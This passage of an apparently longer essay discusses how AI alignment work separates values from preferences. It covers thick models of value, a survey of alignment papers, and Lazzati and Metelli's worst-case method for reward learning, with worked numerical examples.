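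Besides correcting preferences for bias, economists have tried excluding choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, or appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman and colleagues point out that each method depends on a concept that a preference ranking doesn't contain. Somebody has to decide which conditions are distorting, or how much a person must know to be fully informed. Edelman and colleagues call these concepts "thick", the philosophical term for concepts such as cruelty or courage that both describe and evaluate, unlike "thin" concepts such as goodness, which only evaluate.

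They add that designers need a theory of value even to decide what to ask, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons and a designer can use only a few. To learn whether someone values integrity, one might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or keeping a promise and giving in to pressure. Only someone who already understood integrity would think of those questions. The designers who asked the medical annotator to compare reassuring answers with blunt ones must likewise have suspected that people care about comfort.

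This argument shows that designers have to understand values, but they can do that without sharing them. An atheist, for example, can learn which acts a congregation considers blasphemous and ask its members sensible questions about them. So far, Edelman and colleagues have given a reason to want a richer theory of people, which Lewis would also accept.

Their proposal goes further by separating values from tastes, fads and addictions. Their "thick models of value" would pick out "things most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love, responsibility and community. Deciding which values are legitimate is a normative choice, and so is letting most people be the judge. Edelman and colleagues say that their models would not impose particular values, and compare them to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. But a grammar still rejects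 some sentences, and a man who has devoted his life to collecting matchboxes might object if a system classified his passion as a mere taste and gave it less weight. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, so it isn't clear how often such a model would misclassify what people value.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Standards for medical advice would then determine how an assistant trades comfort against accuracy, so its designers would not need to find out how much comfort one annotator wants. They would still have to deal with her beliefs, because if she is wrong about a drug, she will misjudge whether an answer meets the standard. People with false beliefs about what the assistant can do may also negotiate bad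 standards.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers published between 2016 and 2024 and found that most never defined values and used preferences as a substitute. The researchers had not planned to check for a definition, but added the question after noticing how few papers had one. The finding is good evidence that the field says little about what values are, and some evidence that alignment researchers leave their own values unstated. It doesn't show that the assumptions used to separate beliefs from preferences are value judgements.

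### Acting well under every explanation that fits

A designer might not have to choose an explanation. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start with the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the feedback. Most methods pick one member of this set more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action x that solves

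min over x of max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)

where L(r, x) is the loss from doing x if r is the true reward. The chosen action has the smallest possible worst-case loss. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback, because it measures how far the feedback falls short of what the task requires.

The chocolate shop shows how this works. These are the customer's losses in euros, compared with the best package the shop could have sent:

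| Explanation of the bids | Send milk, labelled "sweet" | Send dark, plain wrapper | Pick one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers milk, ignores descriptions | 0 | 10 | 5 on average |
| Prefers dark, biased by descriptions | 10 | 0 | 5 on average |
| Prefers dark, enjoys descriptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to €5, the lowest any policy can guarantee. Now suppose a blind tasting eliminates the top row by showing that the customer prefers dark chocolate. Sending dark chocolate in a plain wrapper then loses nothing, whether the effect of the description was a bias or a real pleasure, so the shop can act well without settling that question, the one that looked most like a value judgement.

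This works only if the set is small. Suppose the shop must also allow for the possibility that the customer hates chocolate, would pay €40 to avoid the dark bar, and bids against his own wishes. If the shop can also send nothing, then by the half-maximal regret bound every policy has a worst-case loss of at least €20. Lazzati and Metelli say that when the worst-case loss is too high, designers must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

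### The choices inside a robust method

The feasible set has to exclude the reversed explanations. One option Lazzati and Metelli list is to assume that a person's behaviour falls short of the best by at most some amount t. The umbrella woman's policy loses 0.8 if she wants to stay dry and 1.0 if she wants to get wet, so setting t at 0.9 keeps the sensible reward function and excludes its reverse. Setting t at 0 would exclude the sensible one as well, and the guarantee would be worthless because the set would no longer contain the true reward function.

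The value of t is a hypothesis about how badly she pursues her goals. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reversed reward function were half as large, her policy would lose only 0.5 under it, and that reward function would re-enter the set. Rescaling is usually harmless, but it matters when a designer compares losses under several reward functions. In the chocolate shop, money provides a common scale. With annotators, a designer has to decide how to compare a large loss to someone with mild preferences with a small loss to someone with intense ones, and that decision can involve a value judgement.

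Guarding against the worst case is a further choice. Lazzati and Metelli make it because they assume no probabilities over the feasible set. Suppose instead that, before any tasting, the shop thinks there is a 95% chance that the customer prefers milk and ignores descriptions, and a 5% chance that he prefers dark and has the bias. Sending milk has an expected loss of €0.50, while tossing a coin has an expected loss of €5. The coin still protects the customer better in the unlikely case. How much extra expected loss to accept for that protection is a question about risk, and the answer may differ between a chocolate shop and a hospital.

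The designer also chooses what counts as a loss. If the aim is to imitate the umbrella woman, copying her has zero loss under every reward function, including the reversed ones. If the aim is to satisfy her preferences as well as possible, copying her has a loss of 0.8 or more. Neither measure is more accurate, because they reflect different ideas of what the machine is for.

If the task is to produce a reward function, the most robust one may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the set contains only two reward functions, one that values milk chocolate at €40 and dark chocolate at €30, and one that reverses these values. Valuing both at €35 is the best compromise, but it describes a customer who is indifferent between them, which neither candidate does. A designer could defend this compromise as a practical choice, but not as a finding about the customer.

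### Evidence that would bear on the disagreements

Realists and constructivists disagree about whether the wife has a belief that exists apart from her stake in her husband's recovery. Her surprise could help decide this. If she privately gave him a 10% chance, his recovery should astonish her, however much she had wanted it, but it should not if she gave him 90%. Researchers could check whether her surprise, her private plans and her brain's response to a new prognosis all imply the same probability. If they did, it would be hard to maintain that the probability was only a way of describing her bets. If they implied different probabilities, there might be no single belief to infer.

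Another disagreement is about how much of a person's outlook an interpreter must share. Researchers could ask religious annotators to rate some answers, then have interpreters who share the religion and interpreters who have only studied it predict the annotators' ratings of new answers. If the outsiders predicted as well as the believers, that would support the view that understanding a value doesn't require holding it.

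People who see these assumptions as ordinary hypotheses and people who see them as substantive value judgements could agree about all these results, but they would still disagree over words such as "bias" and "addiction". A psychologist can record how often a smoker has tried to stop and how he feels after each cigarette, but these records don't settle whether a machine should count his craving as part of his good. If people accepted the same records but classified the craving differently, that would suggest that the facts don't determine the classification. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they do, because people can agree on values as well as facts.

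Designers can calculate whether any of this matters for a particular system. The four ways of treating the frightened annotator's ratings each favoured a different answer for the elderly father. If we treat all four sets of scores as possible, leaving things as they are could score as much as 8 points below the best answer, a care home 4, and an alarm or a daily carer 3. A designer who can't decide how to treat the fear can therefore still rule out leaving things as they are. But a designer who is sure that the fear was only a disturbance would see no reason to consider the other three sets of scores, and would lose a point by recommending the alarm instead of the best answer in the remaining set.
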